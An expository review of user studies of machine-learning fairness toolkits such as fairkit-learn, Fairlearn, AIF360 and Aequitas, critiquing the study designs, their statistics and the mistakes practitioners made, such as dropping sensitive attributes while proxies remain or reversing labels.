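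On the census data, students who used fairkit-learn chose models that were both fairer and more accurate than those chosen with the other tools. Johnson and colleagues suggest that people who have to consider fairness look harder and so find better models. Although a fairness requirement can only rule models out, they suggest this can still raise accuracy because nobody finds the most accurate model possible. They add that an algorithm with a fairness requirement may also explore more solutions, and that fairness and accuracy do not always conflict. For example, a bank that turns down women who would have repaid their loans is making decisions that are both unfair and inaccurate.

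If students with fairkit-learn did better because they searched more thoroughly, some of the benefit came from the grid search and would have appeared without the chart or any fairness metrics. The experiment can't separate these effects, because those students had the search, the metrics and the chart together. Johnson and colleagues write that scikit-learn has no built-in support for exploring different configurations, but it has long included a grid-search function, `GridSearchCV`. A fourth condition, in which students used `GridSearchCV` with AIF360's metrics, would have shown how much the chart added.

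The statistical analysis also has weaknesses. The researchers planned to compare the tools with a two-sample t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. They plot confidence intervals but give no p-values when describing the results. The test assumes two separate groups of people, but the same students used every tool.

### "Up to 67% more fair"

According to the article's abstract, people who use fairkit-learn can select models "up to 67% more fair and 10% more accurate" than the ones they are likely to train with scikit-learn. *Fairkit-learn*, a web page about the project by Johnson, Bartola and colleagues, repeats the claim. The figures more likely come from a comparison with default models, which no student chose, although the wording suggests a comparison with the same students' scikit-learn models. Johnson and colleagues argue that nobody knows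 how often engineers change the defaults. An untuned model may fairly represent a beginner's work, but it is a weak baseline for judging how much fairkit-learn would help a data scientist who routinely adjusts settings.

The article does not show how the figures of 67 and 10 percent were calculated. They could be relative gains based on the differences it reports, 0.30 in fairness score and 0.07 in accuracy. A rise in fairness score from 0.45 to 0.75 would be a gain of 67 percent, and a rise in accuracy from 0.70 to 0.77 would be a gain of 10 percent, but the starting values of 0.45 and 0.70 are guesses.

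"Up to" means 67 percent is the best result among several. If a tool improved five fairness metrics by 67, 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent, the claim would be true even though the average improvement was about 23 percent. The largest gain in fairness and the largest gain in accuracy may also come from different models or datasets.

Percentage changes are also a poor measure of fairness. Cutting a demographic parity difference from 0.03 to 0.01 is a 67 percent reduction, but hardly anyone would notice it. Metrics with the same name can be calculated differently. Johnson and colleagues average the two gaps to measure equalized odds, while Fairlearn uses the larger one, so the tutoring model would score about 0.07 by their method instead of 0.10.

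The claim does not cover AIF360, the only other fairness toolkit in the experiment. The comparison on the balancing task is more relevant to a practitioner who already uses a fairness toolkit, and Johnson and colleagues report a smaller advantage on that task.

### Students as participants, toolmakers as testers

Johnson and colleagues defend their use of students by citing earlier research in which students and professionals behaved similarly on programming tasks. This is reasonable for the part of the experiment that involved learning an unfamiliar library from a tutorial, because only one of the 54 students had used AIF360 before and many professionals would also be new to it. The argument is weaker for the judgement about balance. A credit analyst knows what a defaulted loan costs and which mistakes a regulator will ask about, while a student doing homework has only the two numbers. Professionals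 might therefore choose different points on the same chart, and the chart might help them less if they already had a limit in mind.

The test also suited fairkit-learn in some respects, because its makers set the tasks and had designed the toolkit to find the best balance. They also prepared the notebooks from which students learned AIF360. A team at IBM might have written a different tutorial and set different tasks. However, Johnson and colleagues published the result in which AIF360 beat their own tool, and they put the notebooks online so that others could repeat the experiment. They also point out that IBM and Microsoft had released their toolkits without any peer-reviewed comparison with rivals. They left Fairlearn out of the test because at the time it was only a learning algorithm with no visualisations.

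### A changed decision and a fairer score

Richardson and colleagues recorded that toolkits influenced decisions, while Johnson and colleagues measured the models that people ended up with. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other. If an official rejects the tutoring model after seeing its demographic parity difference of 0.20, the toolkit has clearly influenced the decision. Whether it has improved the decision depends on what the district would have used instead, and on whether parity was the right test when twice as many students in group A needed help. Asking the official how useful the report was would not answer either question.

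A measured score doesn't depend on opinion in this way, since the researcher can check that one chosen model has a smaller gap than another. But the researcher chooses the metrics, so a participant with good reasons to prefer a different measure would appear to have done badly. A good score also doesn't prove understanding, because someone using fairkit-learn can pick a point near the fair end of the chart without knowing what disparate impact means.

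When the students had to find the fairest model with scikit-learn, which has no fairness metrics, all of them named one, but their written reasons often did not justify the choice. Seven created their own metric, and two found and used another fairness tool, FairML. But 21 relied on accuracy or a related measure. Eight of these chose the model with the highest accuracy because they thought an accurate model would handle bias better. Three took lower accuracy as a sign of fairness because they thought making a model fairer must reduce its accuracy. Fifteen students described their choice as an educated guess, and two of those relied on models they had examined with fairkit-learn or AIF360 in an earlier task. Another two assumed that the fairest model was the one that reached the highest accuracy in the shortest time.

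Some of these students may well have ended up with a model that had good fairness scores, which would count as a success in the averages. It therefore helps to collect explanations along with choices, as both teams did. Balayn and colleagues later did the same with practitioners who worked from design briefs for an invented hospital. Explanations written after the task still leave out false starts, such as computing a metric for the wrong column. A researcher can see these only by watching somebody work.

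## Think-aloud sessions with first-time users, 2022

Deng and colleagues watched 11 industry practitioners think aloud while using Fairlearn and AIF360 for the first time. The participants had to find the right page, write the code and decide what the output meant, whereas earlier interviewees had described what they wanted from a toolkit, and Richardson and colleagues' participants had commented on results the researchers had selected. The team also ran an anonymous online survey to see how far its observations held outside the sessions. Lee, Singh and Holstein were co-authors, so the study is not fully independent of the earlier interviews, although it uses a different kind of evidence.

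### From 41 responses to 11 sessions

Forty-one people responded to the call for participants. Twenty-three reached the follow-up stage, 14 scheduled a session, 12 attended and 11 finished. Participation required between an hour and a half and two hours, so the 11 who finished were probably more interested in fairness, or less busy, than the 30 who dropped out.

The sessions were open only to people who had never used a fairness toolkit. This gave all participants the same starting point and let the researchers see what confuses first-time users, which experienced users tend to forget. The restriction also excluded people who had learned a toolkit and liked it, and people who had tried one and given up.

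Participants worked on the tutoring problem, building a model from records of students' performance. They spent 30 to 60 minutes preparing, then tried Fairlearn and AIF360 in a prepared notebook during a 60-minute session. An even split would leave about 30 minutes for each toolkit, including time to read its documentation.

### Why removing the sensitive attribute fails

Nine of the 11 participants treated sex as a sensitive attribute. Seven participants removed sensitive attributes from the data, following fairness through unawareness, the mistaken belief that a model must be fair if its data doesn't include which group a person belongs to.

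Other columns can act as proxies, which carry information about a sensitive attribute without naming it. Suppose a city has 100 people in group A and 100 in group B, and 90 of those in A live in the north but only 10 of those in B do. A model that selects everyone in the north and nobody else selects 90 percent of group A and 10 percent of group B. The demographic parity difference is 0.80, even though the model never received the group column. The model doesn't need to infer anyone's group if it has learned that living in the north was associated with the selected outcome in past records.

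Removing the location column as well may not be enough. If 80 percent of northerners and 20 percent of southerners in each group hold a bus pass, then 74 people in group A have one (72 northerners and two southerners), compared with 26 in group B (eight northerners and 18 southerners). A model that selects everyone with a bus pass still has a gap of 0.48, though few people would think of a bus pass as sensitive information. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives real examples of both kinds of proxy. A name on a CV can reveal someone's gender by itself, while a browsing history can reveal it through a combination of pages, none of which would reveal it alone.

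The participants could have read about this problem in the online documentation for Fairlearn, one of the two toolkits they were trying. The documentation for version 0.5.0, released before the sessions, had an FAQ page that included the question "Why not just ignore the sensitive features?" The answer was that ZIP code is closely related to race in the United States, so a model without a column for race will still pick it up. But someone with an hour to try two libraries has little reason to read an FAQ before anything has gone wrong.

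Deleting the sensitive attribute's column also makes a toolkit harder to use, because a participant would have to restore it before `MetricFrame` could measure any gap between groups. It is safer to keep two tables, one without the attribute for training the model and one with it for checking the predictions. Some mitigation algorithms also need the attribute. `ExponentiatedGradient`, for instance, uses it during training but not for prediction.

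### When leaving it out does help

Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, show that removing a sensitive attribute can reduce the gap between groups' selection rates, often with almost no loss of accuracy. They accept that removal is generally not enough to prevent discrimination.

Part of their argument is that turning a model's estimated probabilities into yes-or-no decisions can magnify a difference between groups. Suppose 55 percent of group A and 45 percent of group B need help, and the only column in the data is the group. An accurate model gives everyone in A a probability of 0.55 and everyone in B a probability of 0.45. If the school helps everyone with a probability of at least 0.5, it helps all of group A and nobody in group B. A difference of 10 percentage points in need becomes a difference of 100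 points in who gets help. Without the group column, the model would give everyone the same probability, and the gap in who gets help would disappear.

In this extreme case, the repair reduces accuracy. If the groups are equal in size, the original model is correct for 55 percent of people and the new one for only 50 percent. Real data contain many other columns that help with the prediction, so losing one matters less. Höltgen and Oliver compared models with and without protected attributes on several datasets and found that those without could be much fairer and nearly as accurate. They also examined a European programme that used a model to assign unemployed people to job training, and found that leaving out the protected attribute would have made the model fairer without making it less effective.

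The deletion may therefore have improved the seven participants' models, made no difference or left a large gap between groups. The participants could find out only by comparing the groups afterwards. They mistakenly treated the deletion as a finished remedy rather than one option to test.

### What happens when the notebook gives a warning

Practitioners who do not look for advice on a website could get it from a tool as they work. In *JupyterLab in Retrograde*, Harrison, Bryson and colleagues (2024) built such a tool, Retrograde, and tested it with 51 data scientists. It monitors what users do in a notebook and notifies them about sensitive columns, likely proxies, missing data and differences in a model's performance between groups. It also keeps track of earlier versions of the data, so it can compare groups even after the user has deleted the column that records them.

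The participants had to build a model that would approve or refuse loans without human oversight. The researchers invented the data. Past approvals followed a rule that did not directly use race or gender, but both influenced the incomes, ZIP codes and types of loan in the records. As a result, the rule approved 60 percent of white applicants and only 13 percent of Black applicants. Harrison and colleagues did not tell participants that the study was about fairness. They assigned 17 people to see notifications throughout the task, 17 to see them only near the end and 17 to see none.

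| Notifications | Used race or gender in the final model | Used ZIP code in the final model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| Near the end | 11 of 17 | 11 of 17 |
| Throughout | 5 of 17 | 8 of 17 |

Continuous warnings seem to have persuaded people to leave out race and gender. If the warnings had no effect, chance would produce a difference as large as 12 against five only about 4 percent of the time. The same warnings had almost no effect when they appeared late in the task. One participant admitted paying less attention to them because "they only popped up at the end." This is a problem for toolkits that people use only once they have a trained model.

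The figures for ZIP code barely changed. Most people who saw warnings throughout took the simple step of leaving out the sensitive columns, as seven of Deng and colleagues' participants did, but nearly half still used ZIP code. Some people in both groups that saw warnings knew about the problem but were unsure what to do. One removed the length of the loan because it was related to race and gender, but kept the amount because it seemed impossible to judge an application without knowing how much money the person wanted. That is reasonable, and no automatic rule about correlated columns would settle whether to keep the amount.

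Still, by one measure, the models of people who saw warnings throughout performed more evenly across racial groups. Harrison and colleagues calculated an F1 score for each group, which combines the share of approvals that were correct with the share of deserving applicants whom the model approved. The average gap between the highest and lowest group scores was 0.33 without notifications and 0.19 with continuous ones. The gap in false positive rates, however, was 0.16 in both conditions. With 17 people in each condition, the researchers warn against treating any of these counts as proportions that would hold for data scientists in general.

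None of the 34 people who worked without continuous notifications calculated their model's performance for each demographic group on their own initiative. Deng and colleagues could not have discovered this, because they gave all their participants fairness toolkits.

### Changing the problem to suit the toolkit

Before comparing groups, practitioners have to decide what the model should predict. Seven of Deng and colleagues' participants first framed the student task as regression, in which a model predicts a quantity such as a final mark. Five of the seven switched to classification, with categories such as "needs help", because it suited the toolkits better.

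The switch can be harmless. A school that offers tutoring has to make a yes-or-no decision about each student at some point. But to turn marks into categories, somebody must choose a cut-off, and the measured unfairness can depend heavily on that choice. Here are the predicted marks, out of 100, of ten hypothetical students:

| Group | Predicted marks | Average | Below 50 | Below 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
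| A | 38, 44, 47, 49, 75 | 50.6 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| B | 41, 43, 51, 53, 65 | 50.6 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The average predicted mark is the same in both groups. If the practitioner defines "needs help" as a mark below 50, the model selects 80 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, a demographic parity difference of 0.40. With a cut-off of 45, the difference is zero. A practitioner who picks 50 because it is a round number would therefore report a serious disparity that a colleague who picks 45 would not.

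Classification also ignores the size of mistakes. If a student's real mark is 20, predictions of 49 and 22 both lead to an offer of tutoring, so they count as equally correct. The difference would matter a great deal to a school that uses the predictions to decide how many hours of help each student needs. A model might be 29 marks out for most students in one group and two marks out for most in the other, and the fairness metric would show no gap.

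The change was not strictly necessary, at least with Fairlearn. According to the documentation for version 0.5.0, its metrics can evaluate any classification or regression algorithm, so a participant could have kept the predicted marks and used `MetricFrame` to compare the average error in each group. According to the current documentation, two of Fairlearn's mitigation algorithms can also limit the average loss (a measure of how far predictions are from the truth) in each group for any supervised learning task. As beginners, the participants probably relied on the examples they found, most of which concern yes-or-no decisions such as granting a loan.

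This is more worrying than an error message, because a participant who gets an error knows that something is wrong. Those who reformulated the task got a number that looked like an answer, but they had calculated it for a somewhat different question from the one they started with. A researcher who saw only the finished notebook would find a correct calculation and might count the session as a success.

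### Copied code and unexamined metrics

Most participants worked by copying example code from the documentation and adapting it to the student data. Only one reasoned about which fairness metric to use.

Programmers often copy examples, and documentation exists partly for that purpose. Copying lets a newcomer get a first result quickly, and seeing a function work may make its explanation easier to follow. With most libraries, users can also spot mistakes in the output, since a chart with the wrong columns looks wrong. Mistakes are much harder to notice with a fairness metric, because a demographic parity difference of 0.20 looks just as plausible as an equalized odds difference of 0.10, and a beginner has no expected value to compare either with.

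In the tutoring example, those two results come from the same model, which fails the first test and passes the second under the district's limit of 0.15. The outcome could therefore depend on which web page a practitioner copied the code from, even if the code ran correctly.

Details within the copied code can matter as much as the choice of metric. An example about loans may treat the label 1 as the favourable outcome, because 1 means that the applicant repaid. Suppose the practitioner's student table uses 1 for "will pass without help" and 0 for "needs help". The code will run, but it will now compare the students whom the model leaves without tutoring. Using the figures from the worked example, this changes some results and not others:

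| Measure | Tutoring counted as the positive outcome | No tutoring counted as the positive outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Lowest selection rate divided by highest | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The third row is the most misleading. The practitioner wants to know whether the model misses struggling students in one group more often than in the other. With the labels reversed, the code instead measures how well the model recognises students who do not need help. The true gap is three times as large as the reported one. The first row is the same either way, so a practitioner who checked only that figure would not notice the error.

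A toolkit could reduce this risk by asking the user to confirm in words what the positive outcome means and which mistake would do more harm. It could also print a sentence with the result, such as "the model finds 70 percent of struggling students in group A and 60 percent in group B", which would be harder to misread than a difference of 0.10. Both measures would also help when an AI assistant copies and adapts the example, since the practitioner may never see the page it came from.

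### Familiar commands and reports for colleagues

Participants liked interfaces that resembled scikit-learn. They already knew its commands, so they had less to learn in the hour. Lee and Singh's interviewees had complained about the steep learning curve, and the sessions suggest that familiar commands make part of it less steep. Familiar commands help less with understanding the metrics, since a participant who can call a function immediately may compute a metric before knowing what it measures.

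Like Lee and Singh's interviewees, the participants also wanted help explaining results to colleagues without technical training, and they wanted visual reports for this. Both toolkits are best at calculating metrics, but the participants wanted to do more than that. Deng and colleagues concluded that future toolkits should help practitioners fit fairness work to their own field, explain it to others and collaborate on it.

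Participants liked Fairlearn's interactive dashboard, which compared groups and models inside a notebook. The dashboard is no longer part of the library. Microsoft now maintains it in its Responsible AI Toolbox, so new Fairlearn users who want it have to find out that it moved. Fairlearn still offers some of the same functions as ordinary charts.

In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested FairAware, a tool they had designed with human resources specialists, on 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. Most participants correctly identified the worst-off group, and time spent on the task was the only significant predictor of a correct answer. This supports the think-aloud participants' hope that people without technical training can take part in the discussion. But identifying the worst-off group is easier than choosing a metric or deciding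 whether a gap is acceptable, and Verheyden and colleagues recommend building checks of users' understanding into such tools before people use them for higher-stakes decisions.

### How much weight the survey can bear

Seventy-one people began Deng and colleagues' survey, 56 completed at least one section and 21 reached the end. Those who did may have been the ones with the most to say about toolkits.

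The raw counts are a better guide than the printed percentages, some of which do not match them. One result appears as 14 of 19 respondents and 79 percent, although 14 of 19 is 74 percent. Two others appear as 10 and 11 of 24, with percentages of 48 and 52. Those percentages would be right for a total of 21, which is also the sum of 10 and 11, so the printed 24 is probably a slip. None of these errors changes the direction of a finding, but a reader comparing the survey with another one should recalculate the percentages first.

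Even a correct percentage would be imprecise. Consider a result of 14 out of 24, or 58 percent. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a proportion from a small sample, has these limits:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.583), n is the number of respondents (24), and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The calculation gives (0.663 ± 0.213)/1.160, so the interval runs from about 39 to 76 percent. The result is compatible with anything from a clear minority to three quarters of practitioners holding this view.

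That interval wrongly assumes that the 24 people were a random sample of practitioners. A cruder calculation shows how much the people who left could have changed the result. If the question applied to all 56 respondents who completed a section, 32 of them gave no answer. The share in agreement would be 25 percent (14 of 56) if all 32 had disagreed and 82 percent (46 of 56) if all had agreed. Neither extreme is likely, but the 24 answers can't rule out a large difference between those who stayed and those who left.

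The survey is still useful for checking whether a difficulty occurred outside the 11 sessions. If 14 respondents report the same need as the participants, the need is not peculiar to a few people. The survey is much weaker evidence of whether most practitioners have that need.

### What 11 sessions can establish

The sample of 11 is small for estimating how common a behaviour is. Seven participants removed sensitive features, which by the same Wilson formula is compatible with a rate of about 35 to 85 percent among similar practitioners. Five out of seven changed a regression problem into classification, and the interval for that is about 36 to 92 percent. The sessions alone don't show that most practitioners do either of these things.

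Finding out which problems exist takes far fewer people. If a problem affects 20 percent of users, the probability that any one participant avoids it is 0.8. The probability that all 11 avoid it is 0.8¹¹, or about 9 percent, so the researchers have a 91 percent chance of seeing it at least once:

1 − 0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.91

A problem that affects 5 percent of users had only a 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43 percent, chance of appearing in the 11 sessions. The team would have needed 48 sessions to raise that chance to 91 percent. Rare problems can still be serious. If one user in 20 reverses the labels and reports a false result, a company with 200 data scientists could have ten people doing so.

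The calculation assumes that participants are independent and typical of the users in question, and that researchers recognise every problem that occurs. The last assumption is hard to meet in a think-aloud session. Researchers can easily notice when a participant stops and says "I don't know what this means", but they can't easily notice when a participant confidently chooses an unsuitable metric unless they already have an opinion about which metric would suit the task.

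A problem's absence from the sessions is weak evidence that users do not have it. A difficulty that none of the 11 participants had could still affect up to about 24 percent of users, since at that rate there is a roughly 5 percent chance (0.76¹¹) that all 11 would avoid it. The problems that did appear are much firmer evidence. Deng and colleagues saw practitioners delete sensitive features, reshape the task and copy code without considering the metric, and a larger sample could not show that these things never happen. That may be enough for a toolkit's developers, who can improve an example or add a warning without knowing whether it will help 35 percent of users or 85 percent.

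### An hour alone with a prepared notebook

The session format may have caused some of the behavior the researchers saw. A participant with 30 minutes to use an unfamiliar library has good reason to copy the nearest example and little time to read about the theory of fairness metrics. With a week, the same person might have read Fairlearn's guidance and chosen a metric more carefully.

Deng and colleagues reply that toolkit users reported the same haste in their own work. This makes the observations more believable, especially since Holstein and colleagues' interviewees also described fitting fairness work in around their real duties. But unlike a session participant, an engineer with a deadline can return to a problem the next morning, ask a colleague what a column means or have someone else review the code, and risks consequences if the result is wrong. The users' reports are therefore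 a good reason to expect shortcuts at work, but they don't show that people take the same ones or that nobody corrects them later.

The prepared notebook probably made the task easier than real work. Participants already had a table of students, so they did not need to negotiate for access, combine records from several schools or find out whether anyone was allowed to record a student's sex. But working alone made the task harder. To choose between the metrics, participants needed to know whether a missed student was worse than a wasted tutoring place, and they had no teacher to ask. This may partly explain why only one participant reasoned about the choice.

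The sessions also had no comparison group, so they cannot show what the participants would have done without a toolkit. In *Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the research by Deng's team as descriptive for this reason and set out to add a comparison. They observed 12 data scientists, each with at least five years' experience, in two sessions of about an hour. In the first, everyone built a model in an ordinary notebook. In the second, on another day and with different data, six people first read a short text about bias, and the other six used the toolkit Aequitas. The researchers turned off the notebook's AI features so that participants had to write the code themselves.

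They counted how many of 12 responsible practices each person followed, such as examining subgroups, comparing several models and checking the predictions for bias.

| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of practices, text about bias | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Average number of practices, Aequitas | 3.7 | 8.2 |
| Checked for bias, text about bias | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Checked for bias, Aequitas | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

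Nobody checked for bias in the first session, which matches what Harrison and colleagues found among people who saw no early warnings. A few sentences about discrimination then prompted four of six people to check, without a toolkit. A session about fairness toolkits gives participants a similar hint, so the people Deng and colleagues observed probably paid more attention to fairness than they normally would.

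The toolkit appeared to add something beyond the hint. Dong and colleagues divided the share of wrong positive predictions in the disadvantaged group by the share in the other group, so a ratio of 1 means equal treatment by this measure. The ratio fell from 2.45 to 1.18 among those who used Aequitas. Among those who read the text, it fell from 2.05 to 1.65, a change that could easily be due to chance. Participants found working with Aequitas more mentally demanding but no more frustrating.

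This experiment also has weaknesses. Everyone did the session without help first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Six people checked for bias with Aequitas partly because the researchers had asked them to use a bias-checking tool. A higher count of practices also does not mean that each one was done well. Someone who copied an example and reported an unsuitable metric would still earn a point for checking, and a researcher would have to listen to that person's reasoning to notice the mistake.

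## Practitioners before and after meeting a toolkit, 2023

In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues gave ten newcomers one problem before they had seen a toolkit and a similar problem afterwards, a comparison that Deng and colleagues' sessions did not include. They also interviewed 20 people who already knew Fairlearn or AIF360. They wanted to know whether toolkits change what practitioners worry about as well as what they calculate. The title refers to the fear that a team will run a metric, tick a box for fairness and give the subject no more thought.

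### Two healthcare tasks and a tutorial

The team at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands recruited 30 practitioners between April and June 2022 through personal contacts, LinkedIn and the toolkits' Slack and Discord channels. It did not pay the participants. Thirteen had at most two years' experience of machine learning, 15 had three to five years, and two had 15 years.

| Participants | Number | What they did |
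|---|---|---|
| Already knew Fairlearn | 11 | Hospital task with Fairlearn available |
| Already knew AIF360 | 9 | Hospital task with AIF360 available |
| Knew neither | 10 | Hospital task, then a tutorial, then the insurance task with a toolkit |

In the hospital task, participants had to investigate whether a model could predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. In the insurance task, an insurer wanted to predict who would use medical services heavily, which could affect its prices. Participants received the data in an online notebook and explained aloud how they would proceed.

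Balayn and colleagues had planted problems in both datasets. In the hospital data, they made region correlate closely with race, so deleting the race column would leave a proxy behind. In the insurance data, they removed some people's weights, mostly women's, so deleting incomplete rows would leave too few women. There were also problems that no fairness metric would detect, such as the unexplained choice of 30 days, or whether an insurer should set prices this way at all.

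The tutorial used a third problem, predicting who will default on a loan. An interviewer explained what algorithmic fairness means, how several metrics work and where mitigation can be applied, then demonstrated one toolkit on a simple model. Five newcomers saw Fairlearn and five saw AIF360. Sessions lasted about two hours for newcomers and about one hour for experienced users.

This design allows a within-subject comparison of each newcomer's work on the hospital task with their later work on the insurance task. Because the person is the same, differences in profession or temperament cannot explain a change. The design also allows a between-subject comparison of newcomers with experienced users. Everyone did the hospital task, so the data are the same, but the two groups may differ in many ways besides their knowledge of a toolkit.

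### One set of interviews, several accounts

The four students whom Balayn and colleagues thank for helping with the interviews each wrote a bachelor's thesis at Delft in June 2022. *Comparison of the usage of Fairness Toolkits amongst practitioners* (Pandey, 2022) compares the two toolkits. *Surfacing Differences in Practices When Building Fair Machine Learning Systems* (Noritsyna, 2022) compares people with and without toolkit experience. *Who Cares About Fairness* (Biedma Nunez, 2022) examines the influence of people's backgrounds, and *Closer or even farther from fairness* (Vasilcoiu, 2022) examines whether toolkits limit the harms that practitioners think about.

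These are almost certainly the same interviews. Pandey, Noritsyna and Biedma Nunez describe the same two healthcare tasks, and Vasilcoiu had the same supervisors. All report 30 interviews except Pandey, who reports 29. Some quotations also match. Noritsyna quotes a senior data engineer who called fairness "just a small checkbox" for some companies, and the 2023 article has the same remark with "many" instead of "some".

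The theses therefore add no new participants to the evidence, and their agreement with the article is not replication. They are still useful because they give details the article omits, and the differences between them show how much the results depend on who analysed the recordings. *Harmful Impacts of ML* (Balayn and Gadiraju, 2025) also reports 30 semi-structured interviews with developers of varying fairness experience, and finds no standard set of concerns or practices among them. These may be the same interviews, so counting them as independent support would be unwise.

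### What the newcomers did differently

Before the tutorial, the newcomers did not naturally think about algorithmic fairness. Afterwards they discussed whether a model's outputs might be unfair, weighed fairness metrics against each other and against accuracy, and suggested ways to reduce disparities, though sometimes superficially. One said that seeing the toolkit work had shown them "it's not only about the dataset, but there's bias everywhere." Experienced users mainly valued toolkits for saving time and for giving them something to show business colleagues who could not code.

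Balayn and colleagues found no evidence that toolkits made practitioners think more or less about harms beyond unfair outputs. These included the use of patients' data without consent, the energy that training consumes, and the possibility that the hospital should not use a model at all.

Pandey's counts suggest a narrow change. Seven of the ten newcomers said they would use the metrics they had just seen, and five said they would use a mitigation algorithm, but only three noticed different harms in the insurance task than in the hospital task.

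Even when practice changed, it did not always improve. One newcomer had needed prompting to define the sensitive attributes in the hospital task but defined them unprompted after the Fairlearn demonstration. The same person then dropped the sensitive attributes and the missing values, which they had not done before. Most of Deng and colleagues' participants also dropped the sensitive attributes, which leaves proxies in place. If dropping missing values meant deleting the incomplete rows, the newcomer also fell into the trap the researchers had set with women's weights. A researcher counting the harms people notice would record progress here, although the resulting model might have served women worse.

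Vasilcoiu concluded from the interviews that toolkits raised awareness of some specific sources of harm, such as questionable attributes and sampling techniques. But Balayn and colleagues saw no effect on harms such as the use of an inappropriate attribute (for example, marital status in a model of hospital readmissions), which they class separately from unfair outputs. The disagreement may come from how each analyst classified a few remarks.

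### Taking a toolkit at face value

Balayn and colleagues judged that 12 of the 30 participants took the toolkits at face value. These participants applied every available metric without considering what it meant, or declared a model satisfactory once certain metrics reached certain values, often having picked the metrics arbitrarily.

| Experience with fairness | Participants | Took the toolkit at face value |
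|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 |
| Some | 9 | 4 |
| Much | 11 | 2 |

The groups of nine and 11 are divided by experience, though they happen to be the same sizes as the AIF360 and Fairlearn groups. The dividing line is probably between one and two years, since nine participants had worked with fairness for six months or a year and 11 for at least two years.

Experience may well protect people from this mistake, but the groups are too small to be sure. If experience made no difference, a gap at least as wide as six of 10 versus two of 11 would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time.

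It is also hard to divide the participants into the careless and the critical, because some gave answers of both kinds in one interview. Eleven said they would compute all the available metrics, but four of them also gave more careful grounds for choosing, such as the cost of different errors or the advice of experts. One participant said that "if the toolkit correctly implements techniques, I have faith in it", but also warned against reasoning that "My metric is good, so my model is good".

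Running every metric can also be reasonable. In the tutoring example, a practitioner who saw that demographic parity and equalized odds disagreed would have a reason to ask which metric suited the school. It would be a mistake to keep only the more flattering result, or to report both without asking that question.

Balayn and colleagues found no notable difference between Fairlearn and AIF360 users in how they thought about harms. Some participants chose Fairlearn, and others AIF360, because it was compatible with their existing code. They also disagreed about which had the better documentation, and often knew only one of the two. But a sample this small could easily hide a real difference. For example, if four of the five newcomers who saw Fairlearn had behaved in some way and only one of the five who saw AIF360 had, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

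By Pandey's count, nine of ten experienced Fairlearn users discussed incorrect labels in the data, compared with two of nine experienced AIF360 users. Only one of these eleven people, a Fairlearn user, raised the subject before an interviewer asked about it. The gap may reflect what the interviewers asked more than what users had learned from the toolkits.

### Other explanations for the change

The newcomers always did the insurance task second. By then they had spent an hour or so on health data and had practised explaining their decisions to a researcher. The insurance task may also have sounded more ethically troubling from the start, because it involved charging people according to their expected illness. If half the newcomers had done the insurance task first, Balayn and colleagues could have separated the effect of the task from the effect of the tutorial.

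They would also have needed a group that did both tasks without a tutorial. Suppose that two of ten people mention unfair outputs in the first task and eight of ten do so after a tutorial. In a comparison group that takes a break instead, the number rises from two to five. The tutorial's own effect would then be

(8 − 2) − (5 − 2) = 3

or half of the apparent improvement. These numbers are hypothetical, and nobody knows what the real comparison group would have done.

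Even with such a group, the tutorial combined a lesson about fairness with a demonstration of software. Ten minutes of explanation without the software might have been enough for some of the newcomers to begin discussing unfair outputs, as a short text about bias was for Dong and colleagues' readers.

The interviewers' questions also influenced participants. To limit this, Balayn and colleagues asked nothing about fairness experience at the start and kept questions about overlooked harms until newcomers had finished both tasks. But while participants worked, the interviewers asked them to explain each step, particularly steps that might cause harm. Noritsyna describes two levels of prompts. An interviewer might first ask about data quality and then, if the participant still missed the problem, ask directly whether the data represented the real population.

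Participants noticed the effect of these conversations. When an interviewer asked whether the toolkit had changed their perspective on harms, one newcomer said yes, but "more after this discussion altogether." After an interviewer mentioned proxies, another participant realised that protecting some variables does not remove bias.

The clearest case is in Biedma Nunez, where interviewers described demographic parity to people who had not met it before, and all of them thought it a good indicator of fairness. After the interviewers explained its limitations with real examples, all the participants decided that nobody should use it to estimate fairness. This is encouraging for people who teach fairness, but it also shows how readily participants adopted the interviewer's view. Newcomers who have just had a fairness tutorial may discuss fairness partly because the person who gave it is listening.

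The study also recorded more of what people said they would do than of what they did. Participants did not have to write code. When someone mentioned a step, the interviewer often supplied prepared code for it, which saved time and gave the participant real results to react to. But this also removed the coding work, where Deng and colleagues had seen people copy unsuitable examples.

Biedma Nunez reports that 26 of the 30 participants spoke of the need to work closely with domain experts or clients. However, Balayn and colleagues report that most participants did not describe making much effort to reach the relevant people.

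The comparison between newcomers and experienced users has a different weakness. Many of the experienced users worked on fairness for a living, and some had contributed to the toolkits or worked for their developers. They also knew the researchers had recruited them for their toolkit experience, so they could guess what the study was about. Noritsyna expected them to approach the hospital task quite differently from newcomers. The main difference she found was that they considered fairness metrics, though some did so only when prompted. Formal training or a job in fairness seemed to matter more than toolkit experience, but she could not separate the two with certainty.

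The study is therefore good evidence that a two-hour session with a tutorial, a toolkit and an attentive interviewer can get newcomers talking about unfair outputs, but it cannot show how much they would do so with the toolkit alone.

### Training, colleagues and employers

Balayn and colleagues attributed much of the variation between participants to how they had learned about fairness and where they worked. The seven participants who had learned through contact with the research community and the three who had learned through interdisciplinary teams all chose metrics by thinking about the specific case. Among the newcomers, who had seen the metrics only in the tutorial, 70 percent talked about looking at all of them without reflecting on their meaning.

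This contrast is much larger than any between the toolkits, but it does not prove that contact with other disciplines improves judgement, because people who already think critically may be more likely to attend a workshop on AI ethics. The evidence about courses is even thinner. One participant who had learned through case studies identified several harms, while four who had taken ethics courses that introduced toolkits reflected on none.

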